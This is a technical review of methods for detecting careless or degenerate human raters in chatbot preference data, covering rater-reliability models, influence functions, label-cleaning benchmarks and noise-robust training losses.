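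FactorBT can detect length rules if it is given a length feature, x, that equals 1 when A is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Raters X and Y from the regression example both picked the longer answer in 160 of 200 pairs. If careful raters would pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time on those pairs, FactorBT estimates that Rater X judged 42 per cent of them on quality and picked the longer answer in 96 per cent of the rest. It estimates that Rater Y judged none of them on quality (w = 0). An analyst would keep Rater X's labels and drop Rater Y's.

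Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a joint model can detect raters who choose by length. Bugakova and colleagues tested screen position and the visual style of search results, which are easier to separate from quality than length is. Shuffling makes position unrelated to quality, but length is part of the answer and often correlates with quality. If every rater preferred long answers to the same degree, the model could explain the pattern equally well by giving long answers higher scores. It can detect a length rule only from differences between raters, so it needs enough careful raters to keep length out of the scores.

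### Fixing the scale and the sign

Unlike in plain Bradley-Terry, the data can't fix the scale of the scores in the heterogeneous model, because its predictions depend only on the product of β and the score difference. Doubling every score and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the ratios between raters' reliabilities. As in latent-class models, there is also a second solution that fits equally well, in which every score and every β changes sign and the ranking reverses.

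Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, encountered the sign problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They fitted the model from five random starting points without constraining the signs. Two runs produced one ranking of the chatbots and three produced its reverse. Requiring the raters' reliabilities to add up to 1 made the runs agree. This amounts to assuming that raters are right more often than wrong overall.

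BoRaEM, a method Shejole and colleagues published in August 2026, fixes the scale by shifting the scores to a mean of zero and rescaling them to a root mean square of 1. It then rescales each β to keep the predictions unchanged. Every rater starts at β = 0.8, assuming that most raters try.

### How BoRaEM alternates between scores and raters

BoRaEM uses the heterogeneous formula, with β between −1 and 1. Fitting scores and reliabilities together is hard because the likelihood can have several peaks. BoRaEM fits them iteratively, replacing the logistic curve with a simpler function that has an exact solution for the scores when the reliabilities are fixed, and vice versa.

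First, it gives every comparison i a weight based on the current estimates:

κᵢ = tanh(mᵢ / 2) / (2mᵢ), where mᵢ = β × (score of the winner − score of the loser).

The weight is ¼ when the model considers the pair a toss-up and falls as the prediction becomes more certain.

Second, it updates each rater. If dᵢ is the winner's score minus the loser's in a comparison that the rater made, then

β = Σ dᵢ / (2 × Σ κᵢdᵢ²).

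The numerator rises when the rater picks the higher-scored answer and falls when they pick the lower-scored one. For a rater who chooses at random, these changes cancel on average, which leaves β near zero.

Third, it updates the answers. Each answer's new score is a weighted average over its comparisons, in which

- a win contributes the opponent's score plus 1/(2βκᵢ),
- a loss contributes the opponent's score minus 1/(2βκᵢ), and
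- the weight is β²κᵢ.

Since opponents' scores change too, BoRaEM solves these equations for all answers together. A rater with β = 0 has no influence, and one with β = 0.2 has 1/25 the weight of one with β = 1 if their κ values are equal. When β is negative, a win lowers the answer's score, so the model in effect flips an inverted rater's labels and uses them.

Suppose a rater judged ten pairs, each with a score gap of 2, and picked the higher-scored answer eight times. The sum of the dᵢ is 16 − 4, or 12. If β starts at 0.8, every κ is 0.208 and the first update lowers β to 0.72. Repeating the first two steps with the scores held fixed brings β to 0.69, where the model predicts that the rater will pick the higher-scored answer 80 per cent of the time, which matches the eight out of ten observed.

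BoRaEM also pulls each β towards zero, so a few lucky or unlucky choices can't produce an extreme value. With the default setting, the estimate for the rater above is 0.60 instead of 0.69. With 100 pairs and the same success rate, it would be 0.68. A β near zero can therefore mean that a rater ignores quality, or just that they have judged very few pairs.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round of updates gets close to the best solution for that round, but their theorem applies only when every score is within 0.1 of zero. In that range, even a fully reliable rater picks the better answer at most 55 per cent of the time. The experiments use a wider range of scores, so they are a better guide to how well the method works.

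### Results on faces and reading passages

Shejole and colleagues used two datasets with known correct answers. In the first, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the second, 624 people made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that the estimated scores put in the correct order.

| Method | Face age | Reading difficulty |
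|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry, fitted by gradient descent | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the face data, modelling the raters added at most 0.2 points. The dataset already excluded people who failed gold questions with large age gaps, so few bad raters remained. Each face also appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, enough for ordinary errors to cancel out. On the reading data, which had no reported cleaning, the best model gained two points.

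BoRaEM and the heterogeneous model share a formula and are almost equally accurate, but BoRaEM is faster. It took 6.6 seconds on the face data, compared with 83 for gradient descent and 138 for Crowd-BT.

### Adding spammers to the data

The gaps widened when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44.4 per cent of the pool. In three separate tests, the spammers chose at random, favoured one side, or gave inverted or misleading answers, and a fourth test mixed all three types. Each spammer had the same expected number of comparisons as a real rater. On faces, BoRaEM and the heterogeneous models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry lost substantial accuracy.

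The distortion formulas suggest that inverted raters do more harm than random ones. For close pairs, adding random raters until they make up 44.4 per cent of the pool reduces the data's worth under plain Bradley-Terry to about 56 per cent of what it was. Adding the same number of inverted raters instead reduces it to about 2 per cent. A model that detects inverted raters can recover almost all of the loss they cause.

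None of the spammers in the tests chose answers by length. Random and position-biased raters fit the model at β = 0, and inverted ones at β = −1. No value of β describes a rater who chooses by length, so the tests don't show how well BoRaEM would handle one.

In an earlier test on the same reading data, Bugakova and colleagues added raters who always chose the left passage, until there were as many of them as real workers. Only FactorBT stayed stable. It was also the most accurate method before they added these raters, whereas Crowd-BT came first in the later comparison. Differences in the code or in the features supplied to FactorBT might explain the discrepancy.

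They also tested it on search results, using workers from a platform owned by the Russian search company Yandex. One dataset paired Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won, although some workers could recognise Yandex's page by its design and tended to favour it. When spammers who always clicked left were added, only FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry put Google ahead at every level of spam. In another dataset Yandex should have won, and half of the added spammers clicked left while the other half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both gave the right result, but Crowd-BT was more stable, even though it models no biases. FactorBT had handled either kind of spammer alone, so a workforce that uses several shortcuts may be harder for it than one that uses a single shortcut.

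*am-ELO* tested detection directly by altering the votes of up to half of 42 Chatbot Arena raters, who had each cast at least 50 votes (4,321 in all). Flagging every rater with a reliability below zero gave an F1 score, which combines the share of bad raters caught with the share of flags that are correct, of about 0.90. Raising the cut-off to 0.005, about a fifth of the average reliability, gave a score of up to 0.95.

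The "random" raters in that test were easier to detect than real coin-flippers. The simulation always changed a vote for chatbot A, half the time to a tie and half the time to a win for chatbot B. Such a rater tends to favor the worse chatbot and gets a negative reliability, whereas a true coin-flipper's estimate would be above zero about half the time. The test also included raters who called every pair a tie. Their reliability is zero because their votes don't depend on which chatbot is better.

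### When each rater gives few answers

Each rater parameter must be estimated from the data, and with little data the estimation errors can do more harm than the bad raters would. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 raters comparing 100 items, with a total of between 2,000 and 100,000 comparisons. When reliabilities ranged from −1 to 1, so that half the raters were inverted, the models with rater parameters did much better than plain Bradley-Terry. When reliabilities ranged from 0 to 1, plain Bradley-Terry did better if each rater had made only a handful of comparisons.

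Estimating both also depends on how many comparisons each answer appears in. Each face appeared in dozens of comparisons, and each chatbot in hundreds of votes. In ordinary preference data, a prompt has two answers, which are compared only with each other. If one rater judged the pair, the model can fit the choice perfectly by giving the chosen answer a higher score, however reliable the rater is, so there is nothing to measure the rater's reliability against. *am-ELO* avoids this by scoring chatbots rather than individual answers, which helps to rank chatbots but gives little information about which answer to a given prompt is better.

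### Letting a reward model supply the comparison

A neural reward model solves this problem because it calculates an answer's score from its text. What it learns from other prompts gives it a prediction for a pair that only one person has judged. The loss for a choice by rater s becomes

loss = −log σ(βₛ × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

The developer can estimate each rater's reliability, β, while training the network or afterward from the network's scores. In joint training, a rater with β = 0 has no effect on the network. Every label needs a rater identifier, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these identifiers are not reliably available.

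As in the regression on quality and length, the network may have learned a length bonus. A rater who always picks the longer answer would then agree with the network on every pair of equally good answers, while a careful rater would agree on half. Reliability estimates based on the network's scores would therefore favor raters who choose by length, and joint training would give those raters still more influence. Adding a length term for each rater, as in FactorBT, might help, but the network would also need enough careful labels to learn quality.

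Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits rater parameters to a neural reward model, though for calibration rather than to find bad raters. PRISM's raters scored answers from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset.

The offset measures the rater's generosity, and the slope measures how strongly their ratings respond to the reward model's estimate of quality. Someone who gave every answer 100 would have a slope of 0 and an offset of 100. Raj pulls each rater's line towards the average, more strongly when the rater has few ratings or inconsistent ones.

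Across 1,394 raters, this reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's score from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6 per cent. Adjusting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5 per cent, so differences in generosity mattered more than differences in responsiveness. One rater had a slightly negative slope after the adjustment, but others may also have been degenerate, because a rubber-stamper's slope is zero and pulling it towards the average makes it positive. An analyst looking for rubber-stampers should examine the slopes before the adjustment, along with their uncertainty.

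The method began to outperform a single line shared by all raters at five ratings per rater. Separate lines that were not pulled towards the average needed 20 ratings per rater to do the same. Accuracy at predicting which answer a rater preferred stayed at 68.3 per cent, because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order.

### Chatbot users as raters

When ordinary users compare two answers to their own question, nobody else judges the pair, and the developer can't insert gold questions or ask for repeats. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to test these users without reading the answers, by generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while a user who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

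If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a user with attentiveness a picks it with probability

½ + a × (μ − ½).

This has the same form as Crowd-BT, with a = 2η − 1, except that a can't be negative. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then calculates the probable attentiveness of each user.

A user's picks alone can't determine both μ and how often the user pays attention. A user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or might be attentive to one pair in five with μ = 1 and pick at random on the rest. Cai and Li therefore suggest that experts first label a few tens of examples to measure μ.

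The test needs fewer picks when the gap between the models is larger. Distinguishing a fully attentive user from a coin-flipper, with an error rate of at most 5 per cent in each direction, takes 8 picks when μ is 0.98, a little over 40 when it is 0.74, and about 270 when it is 0.6.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users with up to 50 comparisons each. Attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin flips. In one setting, a fifth of the users paid attention to only 20 per cent of pairs and the others to 98 per cent. In the other, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 75 per cent. The table shows how often a model trained with DPO beat its starting version, both when trained on all the data and when trained on data from only the 80 per cent of users who seemed most attentive.

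| Model trained, source of prompts | A fifth of users careless | Attentiveness varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 63% → 67% | 58% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer3 | 67% → 73% | 67% → 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 52% → 56% | 51% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer3 | 58% → 66% | 56% → 60% |

Filtering helped in all eight cases, even though it discarded a fifth of the users. The best share to discard depended on the workforce, and stricter filtering worked better when more users were careless. A reward model also decided the wins, so the results show that the filter recovers labels a reward model agrees with, but not that people would prefer the trained models.

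A second test varied the gap between the two answering models, using UltraFeedback prompts and smoothly varying attentiveness. The last column shows the result of filtering by each user's true attentiveness, which a developer would never know.

| μ | No filtering | Filtering by estimate | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

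When μ was 0.5, both answers came from the same model, and the estimates were useless. A very large gap in quality is also a problem, because pairs with one terrible answer can make poor training data. Cai and Li favour a moderate gap.

Real users also ask questions of differing difficulty. If μ is assumed to be 0.74 for everyone, a user whose questions are so easy that the stronger model wins only 55 per cent of the time would look almost careless, with an estimated attentiveness of 0.21, even if they read every word. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, or using a reward model to estimate each user's expected win rate. The second option averages the reward model's predictions over all of a user's pairs, which reduces random errors but not a bias that affects all the predictions, such as a bias towards longer answers.

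The simulated users' only shortcut was to choose at random. If the stronger model wrote the longer answer in 80 per cent of pairs, a user who always chose the longer answer would pick the stronger model's answer 80 per cent of the time. With μ at 0.74, that is more often than a fully attentive user would, so the filter would keep all of this user's labels. A developer could prevent this by showing pairs in which the weaker model's answer is longer about half the time.

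## Can bad labels be found when nobody knows who gave them?

Most public preference datasets have one label per pair and no rater identifier. An analyst cannot test or remove a rater in such data, and can only flag individual labels as suspect.

A single label is weak evidence that its rater always picks the longer answer. Suppose raters who follow this length rule supply a fifth of the labels, while careful raters pick the longer answer 59 per cent of the time. When the longer answer wins, the chance that a length-rule rater gave the label is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.59), or 30 per cent. If the analyst knew that one rater had given ten labels and picked the longer answer every time, the chance that this rater was following the length rule would be 98 per cent.

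Methods that clean labels also look for wrong labels rather than for the raters who gave them. Suppose raters who always choose the longer answer gave 20 per cent of the labels. If the longer answer is better in 65 per cent of pairs, these raters are right that often by accident, and their wrong labels make up only 7 per cent of the dataset.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how one training label affects a model's performance on other examples. The analyst trains a reward model on all the labels and sets aside some checked pairs, whose labels the analyst trusts. For each training label, the method estimates how the loss on the checked pairs would change if that label counted slightly more. In the form that Min and colleagues use,

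influence = −(gradient of the loss on the checked pairs)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's own loss).

The last gradient measures how the loss on the label changes with the model's parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix describing the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse accounts for how much the other labels limit changes to each parameter. The first gradient converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in loss on the checked pairs. A label with positive influence makes the model worse at predicting those pairs, so the analyst treats it as suspect.

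The Hessian of a large reward model is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it. Min and colleagues also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

### Finding length and flattery labels

To test the method, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and set the labels in a fifth of them so that the longer answer always won. This reversed 6.56 per cent of all the labels, much as if raters who always pick the longer answer had labelled a fifth of the data. In a second dataset they reversed 4.17 per cent of the labels to favour the answer that two language models rated as more flattering. The checked pairs were 2,629 in which the shorter answer had won and 171 in which the less flattering one had. Nobody relabelled them,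 so "checked" means only that the researchers trusted Anthropic's labels.

They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reversed label looks more suspicious than an unreversed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Four other measures, including the reward model's confidence in the label, scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

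For length, a word count is a simpler comparison. Every reversed label favours the longer answer, so an analyst could flag every pair in which the longer answer won. This rule would have an AUC of about 0.70 if the longer answer won 57 per cent of the original pairs, as it did in the validation data. The number of reversed labels suggests that the share was nearer 67 per cent in the training pairs, which would give an AUC of 0.64. Influence functions still do better, but they beat a word count by less than they beat the published baselines.

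The method's accuracy depends heavily on which checked pairs it uses. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer answer had won, the AUC fell to 0.202, meaning the method usually ranked the reversed labels as less suspicious than the rest. About 50 well-chosen pairs gave most of the benefit. But with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, which has different kinds of prompts and uses answers from a newer model, the AUC was only 0.620.

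An AUC of 0.80 is also less useful than it sounds when few labels are bad. The paper's appendix gives the false-alarm rate at the cut-off that catches 80 per cent of the reversed labels. From these two rates, an analyst can work out what proportion of flagged labels would actually be reversed, for any assumed proportion of reversed labels in the data.

| | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels among the 15,000 | 984 | 626 |
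| Reversed labels caught | 787 | 500 |
| Other labels flagged | 4,709 | 7,345 |
| Share of flagged labels that are reversed | 14% | 6% |
| Share in the whole dataset | 6.6% | 4.2% |

Removing every flagged label in the length test would discard 37 per cent of the data and cut the share of reversed labels from 6.6 to 2.1 per cent. A stricter cut-off would raise fewer false alarms but miss more bad labels. Some of the "other" labels were probably wrong in Anthropic's original data, so the table understates how many flagged labels deserved suspicion.

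Min and colleagues then reversed the 9.84 per cent of labels with the worst length scores and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50 to 64 per cent on validation pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, and fell from 45 to 38 per cent where the longer one was. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, went from 47 to 49 per cent, no better than guessing. The change shifted the model's scores towards shorter answers, but there is little sign that the scores became a better measure of quality.

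Other tests of influence functions have given mixed results. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90 per cent of mislabelled handwritten digits with under 1 per cent false alarms, but a much less clear separation between good and bad labels on chest X-rays. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that they performed poorly in most settings, and argues that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

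In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the worst-scoring tenth of about 8,500 comparisons between summaries. The reward model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose by 1.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They had also deleted the source texts to save computation, so the model could not check the summaries against them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, split 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. The apparently harmful third did make the model worse, but the apparently most helpful third led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. They also found that a pair could help one model and harm another. A low score therefore depends on the label, the model and the checked pairs together, and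 can't by itself show that a rater was careless.

### How many labels in Anthropic's data are wrong?

Min and colleagues also ran their method on Anthropic's unaltered labels. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels.

| Pairs judged | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
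| 100 most suspect for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 most suspect for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The method clearly finds labels that other people reject, and it was more efficient for length. The two random samples come from different parts of Anthropic's data, which may explain why their error rates differ. Each sample has 100 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 21 per cent for the first and from 25 to 43 per cent for the second.

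Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an estimate in the same range in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*. In their ten-model analysis, described earlier, the average score went against about a quarter of the recorded labels. They also compared the labels in groups of 500 validation pairs with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 96 per cent of the labels in the group that the models supported most strongly, but with only 54 per cent in the group where the average score difference was closest to zero. Doubtful labels therefore extend well beyond the quarter that the models contradict.

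None of these figures is the share of labels from degenerate raters, because careful raters also disagree with each other.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Wang and colleagues use their scores to soften labels instead of deleting them. The new label is the probability that the chosen answer is better, σ(μ), where μ is the ten models' average score for the chosen answer minus their average score for the rejected one. In one pair, a user asked how to study efficiently and the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of advice. Here μ is −5.86, so the probability is 0.3 per cent and training treats the label as reversed. When μ is near zero, training pushes the model to score the two answers about equally.

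The correction looks right for that pair, but models with a length bonus would also flag as suspect correct labels in which a short answer beat a padded one, and in the extreme case would reject every label that favoured the shorter answer. In the workforce described at the start of this section, dropping those labels would raise the length-rule raters' share of the data from 20 to 30 per cent.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on it, and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model. Five of the methods for identifying bad labels have two versions, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The table gives the average score for each version, with removal first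 and flipping second. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| How the method finds suspect pairs | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected answer | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Low score gap in models trained on the same data | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
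| All six public reward models disagree with the label | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Most of the six disagree with the label | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Gap in how much the prompt helps predict each answer | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Removing flagged labels beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three, once by a negligible margin. The likely reason is that flipping corrects a flagged label if it was wrong and spoils it if it was right, so it helps only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Removal discards some good labels but doesn't create bad ones. Among Min and colleagues' 100 most suspect length labels, flipping would correct 47 and spoil 38. At their looser cut-off, it would correct 787 reversed labels and spoil most of the other 4,709.

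Yeh and Li found another reason when they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is much good, so reversing the label doesn't help.

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the score on all four datasets. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its answers won or tied between 65 and 77 per cent of the time. These rates overstate the improvement because they count ties as successes, which puts the break-even point above 50 per cent. The filter is made of reward models and a reward model also scored its results, so the filter and the scorer may share biases, including one towards longer answers.

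It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing wrong labels. Another method ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags. On Anthropic's data, that is less than 4 per cent of the training set, yet the score rose from 6.00 to 6.72. The benchmark doesn't include a version that removes the same number of pairs at random, which would show the effect of using a smaller dataset. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without true labels they can't say how many bad labels each method catches or how many good ones it removes. They also didn't test influence functions.

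### Losses that assume a flip rate

A developer can also leave every label in place and change the training loss to allow for errors. Robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability ε:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

If answer A leads answer B by one point, the ordinary loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.02 for A and 1.65 for B. If A really is better and a fifth of such labels are wrong, the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with clean labels. The correction is therefore right on average without identifying the wrong labels. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the labels contain no information. The guide suggests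 values between 0.05 and 0.2.

A loss that is right on average doesn't recover the information lost to wrong labels. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) flipped up to 40 per cent of labels at random and gave robust DPO the true rate. With 40 per cent flipped, robust DPO won 79.7 per cent of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 55.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, while plain DPO won 79.6 and 55.5 per cent. PrefCleanBench added no errors to its data, and robust DPO on the uncleaned data scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets.

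Nishimori and colleagues propose a symmetric loss, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant, K. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) × loss + ε × (K − loss) = (1 − 2ε) × loss + εK.

The errors rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same and the developer doesn't need to know ε. However, the model learns which answer is better but not by how much. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, a model trained with one such loss won 82.1 per cent of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 60.7 per cent on UltraFeedback, both modest gains over plain DPO.

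### Why a length rule defeats these losses

Both losses assume that an error is equally likely on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues prove that errors favouring one slot reduce to this case, which covers raters who always pick the same side when the sides are shuffled. They list errors that depend on the content of the pair as a limitation. Raters who always pick the longer answer make this kind of error, because they are wrong only when the shorter answer is better.

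The effect is easy to calculate. If p′ is the share of labels that favour an answer, a correction with flip rate ε estimates the clean share p as

p − ½ = (p′ − ½) / (1 − 2ε).

This correction moves every share further from one half, so it never changes which answer has the majority. In the earlier example, length-rule raters cut a shorter answer's share of the labels from 60 to 48 per cent. With ε = 0.1, the correction lowers that share further, to 47.5 per cent. For two equally good answers, it raises the longer one's share from 60 to 62.5 per cent, which increases the length bonus from 0.41 points to 0.51. Training with a symmetric loss doesn't help either, because the model learns to prefer whichever answer has more votes.

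### A flip rate that depends on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of a constant rate. If p is the language model's own probability that the recorded winner is better, their method, FA-DPO, uses

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

with a separate ε for each pair. When ε is 0, this is ordinary DPO. When it is 0.5, the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the model learns the reverse of the label. A logistic regression predicts ε from the answers' lengths, how probable the language model finds them, and the rewards it implicitly assigns. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

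The next table shows how often a model with 1 billion parameters ranked clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly after training on flipped labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's performance barely fell as the share of flipped labels rose from 20 to 40 per cent, but the simulation was well suited to the method. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a logistic formula like FA-DPO's, based on the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair whose score passed a cut-off. FA-DPO therefore had to recover a rule of a form it already assumed, and its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the simulated ones. Human errors are unlikely to follow such a simple formula.

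FA-DPO would still miss raters who always pick the longer answer. Its regression receives the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so it predicts the same ε whichever answer won. It can learn that labels are less reliable when the lengths differ a lot. But it would then rate labels favouring the shorter answer as just as unreliable as those favouring the longer one, even though these raters never pick the shorter answer.

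Including which answer was longer as an input to the regression would remove that blind spot, but the developer still can't tell from pooled labels whether a lean towards long answers comes from raters who choose by length alone or from a slight preference that all the raters share. Without rater identifiers, the developer needs outside evidence, such as expert labels on pairs from the same dataset, including enough pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

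## How can a degenerate rater be told from a sincere one with unusual tastes?

A sincere rater can produce most of the suspicious records described so far. Someone who often disagrees with colleagues may hold minority values, someone who nearly always picks the longer answer may want detail, and someone who approves everything may have received only good answers. To tell these people from raters who follow a rule that ignores quality, a developer needs items on which the two groups would choose differently.

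### Evidence that separates the cases

Padded answers can help distinguish a rater who always picks the longer answer from one who wants detail. The developer adds sentences to an answer that repeat what it already says, then asks the rater to compare the two versions. A rater who wants detail gains nothing from repetition and should usually prefer the original, while one who follows the length rule picks the padded version every time. If a rater who wants detail picks the padded version 30 per cent of the time, they would do so three times in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time. A rater who applies the length rule to half the pairs and judges the rest would pick the padded version 65 per cent of the time, so distinguishing that rater from one who wants detail takes about 20 comparisons.

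To test a rater who approves everything, the developer can insert gold questions with bad answers. A careful rater who spots nine in ten bad answers would approve five inserted answers in a row only once in 100,000 tries. The inserted answers have to be bad by any standard, such as replies to a different question, because a lenient rater may sincerely approve a mediocre answer.

Repeated items expose raters who choose at random, and reworded items show whether a rater responds to the content or the phrasing. Agreement with other raters doesn't distinguish random raters from sincere ones with unusual tastes, because both score low on it.

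Asking raters for their reasons is of limited help. In Wu's experiment, the page sometimes presented a rejected answer as the participant's own choice, and some people defended it. One praised such an answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. When people missed the swap, their explanations did not differ in length or timing from those for real choices. Wu also recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. A rater can therefore follow a position rule without knowing it and give a sincere explanation for every choice. A stated reason is more useful when it names something the developer can check, such as a wrong date, though a chatbot could also have supplied such a reason.

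### How consistent are ordinary raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sincere raters often judge the same thing differently when asked twice. That would weaken tests with repeated or reworded items, which rely on sincere raters being consistent. Some responses are non-attitudes, which people give when they have no opinion. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate".

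Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores from 1 to 100 that 1,500 people gave to chatbot answers in their own conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, using software that measures similarity of meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

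Both figures include differences that may be sensible. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, so in about half the cases the rater had given different scores to different answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the rater had given the higher score to the request the researchers judged more harmful. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In an appendix, they report 54.9 per cent for a pool of 43,933 pairs without explaining what the extra pairs are.

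The clearest evidence of instability comes from the three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the four unequal pairs, 7.9 per cent of raters scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher.

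The researchers also classified by hand 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as confusion or not reading | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
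| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

This classification depends mostly on the content, so it can't identify degenerate raters. If someone moved the slider at random, their ratings would be classified as a non-attitude on the greeting, a constructed preference on Kanye West and an artefact on the repeated prompt. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content were classified as non-attitudes, which is nearly true by definition because the category is for content that gives people nothing to prefer.

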